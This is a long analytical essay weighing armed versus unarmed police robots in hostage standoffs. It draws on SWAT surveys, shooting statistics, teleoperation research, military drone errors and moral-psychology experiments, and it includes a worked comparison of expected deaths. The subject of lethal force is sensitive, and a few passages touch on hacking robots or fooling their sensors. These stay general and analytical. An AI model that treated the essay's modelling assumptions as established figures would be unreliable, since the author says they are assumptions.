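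Suspects' bullets killed two SWAT officers, wounded 15, and hit another ten on their armor, helmets or face shields. Fellow officers accidentally shot four more, who all survived. These numbers cover only operations for which a team had filed a detailed form about its own shooting, so they leave out any officer who was hit when no colleague fired.

The survey has other weaknesses. Fewer than a third of the agencies with SWAT teams took part, and the data ended 28 years ago, before police had today's drones and robot dogs. The survey also left out the easiest cases. When Klinger and Rojek went along on call-outs, several people surrendered to ordinary patrol officers before the SWAT team deployed.

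Newer sources cover more incidents but contain less information about deaths. A national study of SWAT callouts from 2009 to 2013, including warrant raids as well as standoffs, found that agencies were eight times more likely to use less-lethal force than lethal force, according to NPSTC's *NATOA and IACP Release National SWAT Study* (2016). The FBI's database of hostage and barricade incidents has more than 9,000 cases. *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* (Neller et al., 2021) analyzed 7,216 of them from a 35-year period. It says, citing earlier research, that a substantial majority of such incidents end fairly quickly through negotiation, with nobody harmed. But police agencies choose which cases to send to the FBI, and the database covers only incidents in which someone negotiated, so it probably overstates how well negotiation works.

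Some police agencies have no SWAT records to share. *The Case of Ditto Block* (Lichtenwald and Perri, 2018) describes a man who barricaded himself twice in the same department's territory. The department had kept no records of its SWAT call-outs, and federal authorities refused to let the examiner assessing the man's sanity use their restricted barricade database.

### What unarmed robots can do

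Police can use a robot in a standoff to observe, to act without killing, or to kill, and only killing requires a gun or a bomb.

Sending a robot in to look is valuable because going in first is so dangerous. About 60% of the tactical officers in the Mayo Clinic study were among the first to enter the scene where they died. In Lichtenwald and Perri's case, the man predicted what the SWAT team would do during his second standoff, ambushed the officers as they came in, and forced them to stop. If a camera robot had gone in ahead of them, he might have ambushed the robot instead, or the team might have seen him in time.

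In March 2024, a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a State Police robot dog three times. Those bullets might have hit an officer if police would otherwise have searched the house on foot, but if they would have waited outside for him to come out, the robot didn't protect anyone. A robot removes only the danger that officers would have faced without it, and news reports of damaged robots rarely make clear how much that was.

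A robot's camera also helps officers who never go in, such as those in Dallas who could move back once a camera robot was in the corridor. Police can talk through a robot too. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) mentions a trial in which a SWAT unit had a robot with a camera and siren for five months and concluded that it was suitable for hostage negotiation. That is one team's opinion, with no count of lives saved or injuries avoided.

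Robots have also taken weapons from people. In 2016, a Los Angeles County sheriff's robot took the rifle from the man in the open field whom Wanebo describes. Officer.com's *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Sacramento County officials said they had used a drone carrying a magnet to disarm a suspect during a SWAT operation. In both cases, police removed the main reason to kill the man without putting an officer within his reach.

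These cases don't show that robots can usually disarm suspects. A sheriff's office has more reason to announce a drone that came back with a gun than one that the suspect knocked out of the air. The Los Angeles County deputies also had to distract the man before their robot could reach him. Someone holding a pistol to a hostage's head will be much harder to disarm, and a clumsy attempt might make him fire.

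When police have no quick and safe option, they can wait. *Time is your biggest tactic* (Roebuck, 2026) introduces a police podcast about a 16-hour standoff in Bakersfield, California, with ten hostages, suspected explosives and a medical emergency. The FBI flew in its Hostage Rescue Team. Waiting can be hard on hostages even if nobody shoots them, since someone who falls ill may not be able to wait 16 hours for a doctor. An unarmed robot that could bring in medicine or a radio would make waiting safer.

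### A simulated school shooting

The closest thing to an experiment on robots and gunmen simulated a school shooting rather than a standoff, and it measured the number of victims but not harm to officers. McClurg ran it with Alan Wagner at Pennsylvania State University in late 2024. Male volunteers, with an average age of 23.5, played a gunman in a virtual-reality copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a massacre. Each had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled students and teachers as he could.

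Two simulated robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the gunman's way. They were unarmed and steered themselves. "Aggressive" robots raced to where the software predicted he would be five seconds later, and "passive" ones followed him at a distance of five meters. Some robots did nothing else, some had sirens and flashing lights, and some also released puffs of smoke. The results cover 150 people in five groups of 30.

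| Robots in the school | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no distractions | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The best robots cut the number of victims by 47%, a result that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. Across all four robot groups, the average number of victims was 26% lower than with no robot, but after the same correction that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the smoke, and robots that only got in the way helped little, if at all.

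There are several reasons for caution. The volunteers weren't murderers, though McClurg cites earlier work in which people playing the role resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. The robots always knew where the gunman was and had none of the sensor errors and delays of real machines. A real attacker might learn to ignore a robot or destroy it, and smoke might slow students trying to escape. The paper is also unclear about whether the group without robots took part in the same experiment or came from an earlier one. If it came from an earlier one, the comparison is less reliable.

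The study gives some reason to think that a robot can hinder a gunman without hurting him, but it is weaker evidence about standoffs. A school shooter walks from room to room looking for victims who are running or hiding, so blocking his view gives them time. A hostage-taker already has his victim within reach, and smoke could stop police from seeing what he is doing to her.

### Four plans compared by expected deaths

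To see how much arming the robot could matter, suppose police face a thousand standoffs, each with one armed man and one hostage. In each, they can wait and talk, send in an unarmed robot, send in an armed robot to shoot the man, or send in officers.

The comparison draws on Klinger and Rojek's survey for two figures. When police wait and the hostage survives, the gunman dies in 7% of cases, by suicide or police gunfire. The survey counted two officer deaths and about 9,500 barricade and hostage call-outs, or about 0.2 deaths per thousand standoffs. The comparison uses one officer death per thousand instead, because some deaths are probably missing from the survey.

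The other figures are assumptions:

- If police wait, there is a 2% chance that the man kills the hostage, and if he does, he dies too.
- An unarmed robot halves the risk to officers by letting them stand farther away, and changes nothing else.
- An armed robot removes all risk to officers and always leads to the gunman's death. In 10% of cases the hostage dies as well, because the operator hits her or the gunman shoots her first.
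- When officers go in, an officer dies in 2% of cases, the hostage in 10% and the gunman in 60%.

| Plan | Officers killed | Hostages killed | Gunmen killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and talk | 1 | 20 | 89 | 110 |
| Unarmed robot | 0.5 | 20 | 89 | 109.5 |
| Armed robot | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Officers go in | 20 | 100 | 600 | 720 |

The armed robot protects officers slightly better than the other plans. It saves one officer per thousand standoffs compared with waiting, and half an officer per thousand compared with the unarmed robot. Even if standoffs were ten times as dangerous for officers, the same plan would lead to the most deaths.

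The result depends mainly on the assumed 2% chance that the man kills his hostage if police wait. If that chance were about 10%, waiting would lead to as many innocent deaths on average as sending the armed robot. Above that, sending the armed robot is better if the gunman's life is given no weight. The threshold rises to about 18% if his life counts a tenth as much as the hostage's, and to about 53% if the two lives count equally. When a gunman has already shot one hostage and is counting down to the next, the chance is well above all of these thresholds.

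The robot's accuracy also matters, but less than one might think. Even if the armed robot never harmed a hostage, using it in all thousand standoffs would save 21 more officers and hostages than waiting would, and would kill about 910 more gunmen, or about 43 for each officer or hostage saved.

The armed robot does better in the table if the only alternative is to send in officers, which is the comparison behind the duty to avoid unnecessary risk. Compared with sending officers, the robot saves 20 officers but kills 400 more gunmen, because it can't arrest anyone. If officers would have killed every gunman anyway, the robot is clearly better. But police who are ready to storm a room have usually decided that waiting is too dangerous, and whether they are right again depends on how likely the gunman is to kill.

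The same reasoning applies to Dallas, with the officers and students within Johnson's range in the role of the hostage. Johnson had already killed five people that night, and the chance that he would have killed again before morning could easily have been above 10%. It would have been lower if police could have contained him from farther away. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance.

Commanders might be able to make better guesses with scoring tools. Neller et al. used the FBI's cases to build two, one for the chance that a standoff ends in negotiation or surrender and one for the chance of violence after it begins. Both predicted outcomes acceptably in cases that weren't used to build them. Violence after the start is not the same as a hostage's death, and a score based on past cases can't predict what a particular suspect will do in the next minute. Still, a score that put the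 risk of violence at 2% would be a good reason to keep talking.

Better figures for armed robots are unlikely soon, because the Dallas case alone is too little for a statistical comparison of standoffs with and without them. Unarmed robots are common enough to study, but the FBI's annual reports on officer deaths do not show whether police had one at the scene. For every standoff, departments would need to record whether a robot went in, how close the officers were and how it ended. Klinger and Rojek tried something similar when they asked SWAT teams for a standard report after each operation. Fewer than one agency in ten sent any, and seven agencies supplied more than half of the 476 reports.

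## Mistakes by officers on the scene and by remote operators

American police have killed someone with a robot only once, so nobody can estimate how often armed robots make mistakes. Officers' mistakes are easier to count, though the records are incomplete. The best evidence on remote operators comes from research on people who steer machines through a camera and from military drones. Officers and operators can both misjudge whether someone is dangerous, hit the wrong person or have their equipment fail, and using a robot changes some of these risks more than others.

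### Guns that turn out not to be guns

California police agencies must report every encounter in which an officer fires a gun. The California Department of Justice's *Use of Force Incident Reporting 2025* (2026) lists 204 people whom police shot in 2025 and 42 whom they shot at but missed. Officers believed that 122 of the 204 had a firearm, but agencies confirmed a firearm for only 97 of the 204. At least 25 of the 122, or about one in five, had no real firearm. The number is higher if some of the 97 had guns that officers had not noticed.

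Replicas probably explain most of the gap, since 19 of the 204 people had one. Another 13 had no weapon at all. Officers may have correctly believed that most of those 13 were unarmed, because they reported that when they fired, they believed ten of the 204 people were unarmed.

Older figures from Dallas look worse. *Factors associated with civilian and police officer injury during 10 years* (Paddock, Jetelina et al., 2019) covers 177 incidents between 2005 and 2015 in which Dallas officers fired with a civilian present. Police found no weapon in 22% of them. This figure only approximates the share of mistakes. It may include cases where an officer fired during a struggle for his own gun, without thinking the person had one. It also leaves out some mistaken shootings, because the researchers counted toy guns as "other weapons."

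Both sets of figures cover only shootings and leave out the times an officer decided not to shoot. *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, by Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, compares 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 occasions when officers drew a gun and did not fire. Officers therefore held their fire in about 89% of these cases. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. Sending a robot in an officer's place makes an injury to an officer much less likely, so it might prevent some shootings. But the injury may only be a sign of how violent the suspect was, in which case removing the officer would make less difference.

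Replica guns can be hard to recognize, as in a hostage case in Fremont, California. On July 24, 2026, callers at an assisted living facility reported that a man with a gun and a duffel bag was holding two people hostage, according to the Fremont Police Department's *OIS on 7/24/2026* (2026). In a community room, officers found a 62-year-old man with what looked like a firearm, focused on two people. Police shot him, and he died in the hospital. No resident was hurt, and one officer had minor injuries.

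The gun was an airsoft gun, which fires plastic pellets. Body-camera video described in *BWC* (Putman, 2026) shows the man pointing it at the hostages and at officers. The officers knew what the callers had reported and could see where he aimed, but they could hardly have told from across a room what the gun fired. He had taken his own mother and two sisters hostage after a family dispute, according to KTVU's *Deadly Fremont police shooting stemmed from family dispute*, though police mention only two hostages. The officers may not have known they were his family, and knowing would not have reassured them much, since people sometimes kill their relatives.

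An operator using a robot in the doorway would have seen the same object pointed at the same people, and waiting for him to fire would have risked the hostages' lives. A robot would have helped more if he had aimed only at the officers, because the operator could then have waited without endangering anyone. It might also have helped if police had had time to find a relative who knew about the gun. Replicas are too common to ignore. KTVU's *Oakland police kill man armed with replica gun at gas station* (2026) reported that Oakland police killed a man who had a replica gun at a gas station in November 2026.

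### What fear and hurry do to judgment

People who want to send robots often say that a frightened officer makes worse decisions than a safe one. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012), a Dutch study, tested this fairly directly. In it, 36 police officers responded to videos of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. A device that could fire small plastic bullets at the officers was switched on in one condition and off in the other. When it was on, officers shot surrendering suspects more often and aimed less accurately. Their eye movements barely changed, so the researchers concluded that frightened officers rely more on what they expect to see.

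Time pressure has a similar effect. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002), students played a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare men holding harmless objects. With 850 milliseconds to respond, they made few mistakes, and the race of the man on the screen mainly affected how fast they reacted. When the limit was cut to 630 milliseconds, they made more mistakes and wrongly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Trained officers usually do better than students on such tests, but having less time plausibly leads them to make more mistakes too.

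If these results carry over to real standoffs, operators should shoot fewer harmless people than officers in the room do. They would still make some of the same errors, though, because much of what people expect to see comes from what they have been told. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor (2020) put 306 officers in a firearms simulator, where a man pulled a phone from his pocket. About six in ten officers shot him if a dispatcher had told them he appeared to have a gun, compared with fewer than three in ten of those who had heard nothing about an object. The officers made this mistake even though nobody in the simulator was in danger, so an operator who has heard the same report may make it from a safe room.

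Training can also reduce the effect of fear on officers' shooting, without a robot. In an experiment Oudejans published in 2008, 17 officers shot less accurately at an opponent who fired back with paint cartridges than at cardboard targets. Nine then practiced for three hours against such an opponent, and the other eight practiced on cardboard. Afterward, the nine shot equally well with and without someone firing back, while the eight had not improved. The groups were tiny, but three hours of training costs far less than an armed robot.

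### Bullets that miss

Officers miss often, and how often depends on what researchers count.

| Police | Years | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 1987–1992 | 271 intentional shootings at suspects | 49% hit |
| Dallas | 2005–2015 | 177 shooting incidents | a civilian injured in 61% |
| California | 2025 | 246 people whom police shot at | 83% hit |
| Los Angeles, apparently | 2014–2018 | individual bullets | 32% hit |

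The Philadelphia figure comes from White's *Hitting the Target (or Not)* (2006), which used internal police investigations disclosed through a lawsuit. The last row comes from Pistol Wizard's *Police Shooting Stats*, a page on a hobby site, and deserves less trust.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. If an officer fires three bullets, each with an independent 32% chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is about 69%. A department can therefore hit most of the people it shoots at even though most of its bullets miss. The California figure may also be high because several officers often fire at the same person.

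Donner and Popovich (2018), in *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, avoided that last problem by studying only Dallas shootings with one officer and one suspect, 149 in all according to The Tactical Wire's *Editor's Notebook* (2023). They too found that officers were often inaccurate, and they asked whether 50% is perhaps "the best society can expect," as the newsletter article *Field Shooting Accuracy Study* reports.

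White found that distance, the suspect's actions, and the officer's approach and preparation predicted whether an officer hit, but lighting and the type of gun did not. He also cites a 1989 study in which accuracy fell as the threat to the officer grew, which fits the Dutch experiments. But the officers who missed in these studies were mostly on patrol, and a standoff usually brings out a tactical team. Paddock and colleagues found that the odds of injuring a civilian were about six times as high when a tactical or special operations officer fired as when a patrol officer did. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 28, and it doesn't adjust for other differences. Still, it suggests that comparing a robot with the average officer makes the robot look too good.

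The danger to a hostage depends more on where missed bullets go than on how many miss. In 2013 a gunman in Hempstead, New York, held a 21-year-old student, Andrea Rebello, in front of him and pointed his gun at a police officer. The officer fired eight times. Seven bullets hit the gunman, which is very accurate shooting by the standards of the table, but the eighth killed Rebello.

Nobody seems to know how often police hit a hostage or a bystander. California stopped collecting data on "innocent bystanders" in 2023, a category that included kidnapping victims and passengers who could not leave a car. The state's figures therefore can't be used to check the four-plan comparison's assumption that hostages face a 10% risk when officers go in.

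A robot with a rifle could plausibly shoot more accurately than an officer, because its mount doesn't tremble and the operator can bring it closer than an officer could safely go. But American police are not known to have shot anyone with a gun mounted on a robot, so there are no results to include in the table. The video link also creates problems when the scene keeps changing.

### What an operator cannot see or hear

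A person standing in a doorway can see roughly 180 degrees at a glance, and more by turning her head. A camera with a 60-degree lens shows a third of that. Robot operators compare it to looking through a soda straw. An operator may watch a gunman closely and not notice a second person come out of a closet beside him. If she turns the camera to check the rest of the room, she stops watching the gunman.

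A single camera also gives the operator little sense of depth. An officer in the room can tell whether a hostage is half a meter in front of the gunman or beside him, while an operator has to infer it from size and overlap. Microphones lose the direction of sounds, and the robot's motors may drown out quiet ones. These limits help explain Enemark's worry that a remote officer can't read a person's manner.

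Delay between a remote operator's command and the robot's response can cause mistakes. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware asked people to move a cursor onto targets on a screen while the computer delayed its response. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, people took 64% longer than with almost no delay, and their error rate rose by 214%. A hostage struggling at one meter per second moves about 22 centimeters in 225 milliseconds, which is more than the width of a head. When the delay grows to about a second, operators tend to stop steering continuously and instead make a small move, wait to see what happened, and make another, according to a review by Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*.

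A cable or a good radio link keeps the delay short. The delay matters little when the target is lying still behind a corner, but a great deal when he is dragging a hostage across a room.

### When the machine fails

In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) collected failure records for 15 models of ground robot, mostly from military field tests and search-and-rescue work. On average a robot ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures come at a steady rate, a robot has a 5% to 15% chance of failing in a one-hour mission. Common causes included unstable control systems, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video. Many of the failures were minor, and robots have improved since 2005, but there seem to be no comparable public figures for the robots police use today.

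Equipment also failed in Dallas, where Borchardt pressed the detonator twice without effect before a teammate used the backup. If the backup had failed too, police would have had a pound of explosive next to Johnson that they could neither set off nor safely retrieve. An officer's gun can also jam, and officers sometimes shoot each other by accident, as four did in Klinger and Rojek's survey. But an officer whose gun jams can still step back, shout a warning or take cover, while an operator who loses the link can no longer act through the robot.

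Hacking is a less likely danger in a standoff, but it is possible. In late 2008 the US military discovered that militants in Iraq had recorded video from American drones with software that cost about $26. In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday showed that he could take over a type of drone that police and fire departments used, because its radio link was poorly protected. A cornered gunman is unlikely to have the equipment or time to hack a robot, but an accomplice outside might, or someone might tamper with the robot beforehand.

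The gunman can interfere with a robot in simpler ways. Colledanchise (2021) points out in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* that people can trap or divert a robot by putting boxes in its way. He also got commercial image software to identify a paper printout of a fire extinguisher as a real one with 94% confidence. The paper describes possible attacks without counting actual ones, and it mostly concerns robots that make their own decisions. But a blanket over the camera would also stop a human operator from seeing.

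One of Colledanchise's examples is a real case in which police shot at an autistic man because they thought he was holding his therapist hostage. He places it in California, but it happened in North Miami, Florida, in 2016. The man was holding a toy truck. A SWAT officer fired a rifle from about 150 feet away and hit the therapist, who was lying on the ground with his hands up. The officer misjudged the threat and then hit the wrong person, and at that distance he was in some ways like a remote operator. A robot with a camera ten feet from the pair could have shown police the truck.

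### What military drones can teach

The closest large body of evidence on killing by remote control comes from war. Larry Lewis, then a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, which advises the US military, used classified data to compare air strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011. *Changing of the Guard* (Lewis and Holewinski, 2013) reported that a drone strike was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. It recommended more training for drone crews in how to avoid harming civilians.

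The finding conflicts with the view of Gross and others that drones should spare civilians because they can watch for longer. But it is hard to check, because outsiders can't see the data and so can't tell whether drones attacked in more crowded places or on weaker intelligence. The comparison also covers only one year in one war, and drone crews may have improved since.

Lewis's result applies only in part to a standoff. Lewis did not compare remote operators with people on the scene, because pilots of crewed aircraft also look at the ground from far away, often through a camera. A missile endangers everyone near the target, but a robot's rifle doesn't have to. Drone crews often had to work out who a person was, while police at a standoff usually know who has the gun. Still, Lewis's result is a good reason not to assume that a safe operator with a good camera will make fewer fatal mistakes.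 Training probably matters at least as much.

Remote operators can make fatal mistakes, as an American drone strike in Kabul showed on August 29, 2021. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organization, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack. Drone crews and analysts followed Ahmadi's Toyota for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he loaded into it for explosives. The military defended the strike at first, then admitted the mistake on September 17, after journalists had reconstructed his day.

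The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the laws of war. He said the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice.

The people who made this mistake were in no personal danger, had hours of video and could consult each other, which are the main advantages that supporters of police robots expect an operator to have. But the crews had no way to test their belief, since they could not call out to Ahmadi or ask him to open the car. Police at a standoff can usually talk to the suspect and to people who know him, which makes a mistake as complete as the one in Kabul much less likely. They can still make smaller mistakes of the same kind, such as taking an ordinary bag for a bomb after someone reports one.

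### What an operator gains

Nobody can shoot the operator, so she can take longer to decide than an officer in the doorway and never has to fire first to save her own life. Other people can also watch the video live and replay a few seconds she missed.

The best-known example is in Chula Vista, California, where police began flying drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls in 2018. Isaacs and colleagues describe how the video goes to a control room and can also go to the phones of officers on their way to the scene. By 2023 the drones had answered more than 16,000 calls. On one call about a man with a gun, the drone arrived before the officers, and its operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter when the man lit a cigarette with it, so the officers arrived knowing he was not armed. Taylor's experiment suggests how valuable that information is, because it shows how often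 officers shoot when they have been told that a person is armed.

That is one success, and a police department has little reason to publicize a case in which drone video made a harmless object look like a weapon. A count of both kinds of result among the 16,000 calls would be useful. The drone in this case was also unarmed, and it corrected officers; its operator was not deciding whether to kill.

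Operators could guard against the Kabul kind of mistake by having a second person, who hasn't heard the emergency call, watch the video. If she sees a phone where the operator sees a gun, they should look again. There would be no time for this if a hostage were about to be killed, but most standoffs include many hours when the check would cause no harmful delay. Distance might also make operators more willing to kill, and killing remotely might harm them afterward, but these problems are separate from misreading the video.

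### Explosives make every mistake worse

Police have killed with a robot only by using a bomb, which has none of the precision that might make sending a robot safer than sending an officer.

Police1 describes a hostage case in Fresno, California, that lasted about 90 seconds. A woman with a knife grabbed a 68-year-old woman and used her as a shield. An officer told the attacker six times to drop the knife, then fired once from 10 to 20 feet away and killed her. No robot could have reached them in time, and an explosive charge big enough to kill the attacker would almost certainly have killed the hostage too.

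The Bakersfield standoff in June 2026 lasted much longer. The Associated Press' *Suspect who took 10 people hostage in California standoff has been shot* (2026) reported that the man had warned he had strapped explosives to himself and to some of his ten hostages, and that the FBI eventually shot him. Police had many hours to prepare a robot, but its bomb might have killed the hostages and set off any explosives they were wearing.

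Someone targeted by mistake, such as a man holding a toy gun, is also more likely to survive a bullet than an explosive. Of the 132 people whom Philadelphia police hit, 94 survived. In Dallas, 46 of the 108 shootings that injured a civilian did not kill one. Someone a few feet from a pound of plastic explosive will probably die. An officer can also stop firing if the man drops his gun after the first shot, but an operator can't stop an explosion once it has been set off.

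A smaller charge would be less dangerous to people nearby but also less certain to stop the gunman, and a wounded gunman might turn on his hostage. Police can reduce this problem only by choosing when to use a bomb. The Dallas charge was less dangerous to others than it would have been in a room with hostages, because Johnson was around a corner and the officers knew their own positions, though they may have known less about where the students were.

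### What a trial could settle

On present evidence, a robot would probably prevent some shootings in which an officer mistakes a phone or an empty hand for a gun and nobody else is in danger. It would do little when someone points a replica gun at a hostage, as in Fremont, because the operator sees the same thing an officer would and is under the same pressure to act. A robot with a rifle might reduce stray bullets if the scene was still. However, the operator would have a narrower view than an officer on the scene, the robot may stop working, and a bomb would put anyone nearby at much greater risk. A robot used only for video and conversation keeps most of the benefit, since officers can use its video to correct mistaken beliefs and are no worse off than before if it fails.

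Police could test much of this without harming anyone. Suppose researchers recruit tactical officers and build a mock apartment in which an actor holds a real-looking gun, a replica, a phone or nothing, sometimes with a second actor as a hostage. They assign each officer at random to one of three conditions:

- The officer stands in the doorway, and the actor can fire paint cartridges at him.
- The officer stands in the same place, but knows that nobody can fire at him.
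- The officer sits in another room and sees and shoots through a robot.

The difference between the first two groups would show how much fear contributes to mistakes, and the difference between the last two would show how much the camera and the delay contribute. The usual comparison, between an officer in danger and an operator in safety, mixes the two effects. If fear caused one officer in five to shoot a harmless person and safety halved that rate, the trial would need about 200 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also let the robot fail at a realistic rate and send some officers a false report of a gun. They should record the people police failed to stop as well as those they shot wrongly, because an operator who never shoots anyone would look perfect if only mistaken shootings were counted.

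To learn what a bomb does to people behind a wall, which paint cartridges can't show, a department could build a copy of the Dallas corridor, put mannequins with pressure sensors where the officers and students might have been, and set off a pound of explosive at the end of the corridor.

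## How distance affects the willingness to kill and the operator's mental health

Many people expect distance to make operators too ready to kill, even when they read the scene correctly, and some also expect it to spare the operator guilt afterward. Nobody has tested either idea on police who kill by robot, so the evidence comes from moral puzzles, laboratory experiments and military drone crews.

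### Detachment and fear

According to an essay on the website E-International Relations, it is well known in military psychology that killing from a distance is generally easier than killing up close. The essay cites Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, who ranked kinds of killing by distance, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing, and argued that soldiers resist killing less as the distance grows. Grossman drew mostly on interviews and war histories. He also relied on the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most American riflemen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy, but later historians found little sign that Marshall had collected the data.

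Still, a robot could plausibly weaken an officer's resistance to killing. The operator sees the man only on a screen, and after calling him "the target" for four hours may stop thinking of him as a person. Sharing the decision may also reduce the guilt. In Dallas, one officer thought of the bomb, his sergeant agreed, the chief approved it, and a teammate set it off with a backup detonator, so each could feel responsible for only part of the killing.

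Others argue that a safe operator has no need to fire first. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, grants that safety may make police too ready to kill, but thinks an officer's fear may explain the death of Philando Castile, which the Dallas marchers were protesting. Kristian (2020), in *Bad Cop, No Robot*, adds that a robot may make the suspect more or less afraid, and so more or less likely to fight.

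The arguments about fear and detachment mostly concern different killings. Fear explains why an officer shoots a man who reaches for his phone. Detachment, if it exists, would make it easier to decide in the fifth hour of a standoff to stop negotiating and kill the suspect. A robot could therefore prevent some hasty killings but cause some deliberate ones. The risk of deliberate killings matters because police plan most robot operations slowly.

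### Roff's remote trolley problem

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military robots, wrote about Dallas on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She does not dispute that police had grounds to kill Johnson, but she objects to the claim that force by robot is calmer because a robot feels no fear. She argues that the human operator still feels it. She compares the operator's situation to a remote version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several.

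Her evidence comes from an experiment by Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They approached people in public places in New York and Boston and paid each of them $3 to judge a story. A runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workmen. A sixth man, wearing a heavy backpack, is on a footbridge over the track. A bystander named Joe can make him fall in front of the trolley, which will kill him and save the five. Each person read one of four versions:

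- Joe pushes the man with his hands (154 people).
- Joe pushes him with a pole (72 people).
- Joe stands beside the man and opens a trapdoor under him with a switch (160 people).
- Joe opens the trapdoor with a switch from far away (82 people).

Roff reports that 31% of participants approved when Joe pushed the man with his hands, 59% when he used the switch beside the man, and 63% when he used the remote switch. She concludes that people become twice as willing to kill the man when the killing is remote.

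But nearly all of the increase came from replacing the push with a switch. In the version that 59% approved, Joe uses the switch while standing next to his victim. Moving him away added four percentage points, and Greene and colleagues found no significant effect of distance on how acceptable people rated the killing. Their groups of 160 and 82 people were too small to rule out a modest effect. The true effect of distance could plausibly be anything from a 9-point fall in approval to a 17-point rise, which would support Roff.

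The important factor was what Greene and colleagues call personal force, which a killer uses when his own muscles move the victim. Participants judged pushing with a pole about as bad as pushing by hand. In the other experiments, personal force mattered only when Joe intended the harm. Greene and colleagues do not count firing a gun as personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet. An officer who shoots a man from the doorway therefore already uses no personal force, like Joe when he stands beside the man and uses the switch, so sending a robot changes only the distance.

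A different version of Roff's worry could still be right. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, admits that personal force can't explain everything, since people recoil even from firing a fake gun at someone. One explanation he finds promising is that people learn to feel bad about kinds of action that usually do harm, and still feel bad when they know a particular case is harmless. If so, a pistol may trouble an officer more than a joystick, because she has learned to associate pistols with death and joysticks with moving a machine around. The operator's controls would then make killing easier even if she sat in the next room.

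Trolley experiments are weak evidence about standoffs. Greene and colleagues asked people to judge whether Joe's act was acceptable, not to kill anyone themselves, and the man on the footbridge, unlike a gunman, is innocent. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue that people find such puzzles amusing rather than sobering, and that the puzzles don't prompt the same thinking as real moral situations. FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists a 2024 attempt to reproduce the personal-force result as "mixed" (*Pushing moral buttons*). Personal force again made killing less acceptable, but the attempt reproduced only part of the original findings.

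A reader who commented on Roff's post also pointed out that nobody is threatening the person making the choice in the trolley problem, so it leaves out the pressure to shoot first, which the robot removes. Roff asks whether stress and distance together make people more willing to kill than either does alone, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Experiments in which people believed they were doing harm

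In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Each version of the experiment had 40 volunteers. When the man was in another room and could only pound on the wall, 65% of them went on to the highest shock. That fell to 40% when he sat in the same room, and to 30% when the volunteer had to press the man's hand onto a metal plate.

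Milgram also had the experimenter leave the room and give orders by telephone, and only about one volunteer in five obeyed to the end. A robot's operator is farther from the suspect than an officer in the doorway but often closer to the commander, who may be standing behind her chair. Both differences would make her more likely to carry out an order to kill. However, Milgram's volunteers were ordered to hurt an innocent man, and some suspected that the shocks were fake.

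The experiment closest to remote killing used insects. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues showed 317 students a machine that seemed to grind up ladybugs. Each student received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and had to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine, and others watched and listened by video link. Half of the remote group thought the machine was in the same building, and the other half thought it was across the country.

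In one experiment, students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than students who operated it remotely. Moving the machine across the country did not significantly increase the number killed. The team concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. If the same is true of killing people, an operator in a van outside the building may be as detached as a drone pilot in another state. But a student sparing a ladybug because it is cute is very different from an officer deciding whether to kill a man who has shot someone.

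Newer experiments on robots and police have not tested how operating a robot remotely affects the willingness to kill. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), volunteers steered robots nearby and 10,000 kilometers away and rated the two almost the same, though one said that controlling the nearby robot, unlike the distant one, felt "nothing like a video game." None of them had to hurt anyone. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* covers 659 Milwaukee officers who used realistic handguns to respond to filmed suspects. They were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not behaving aggressively. Because the officers all used handguns, the results can't show how using a robot would change their decisions.

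McClurg put volunteers in the role of the gunman. Researchers could reverse that experiment by having tactical officers confront a gunman in a virtual building who is contained, talking and certainly armed. Some officers would control an armed robot, while others would stand behind virtual shields with a rifle. The gunman would be set to surrender after forty minutes, but the officers wouldn't know this. Researchers would measure how long each officer waits before killing him.

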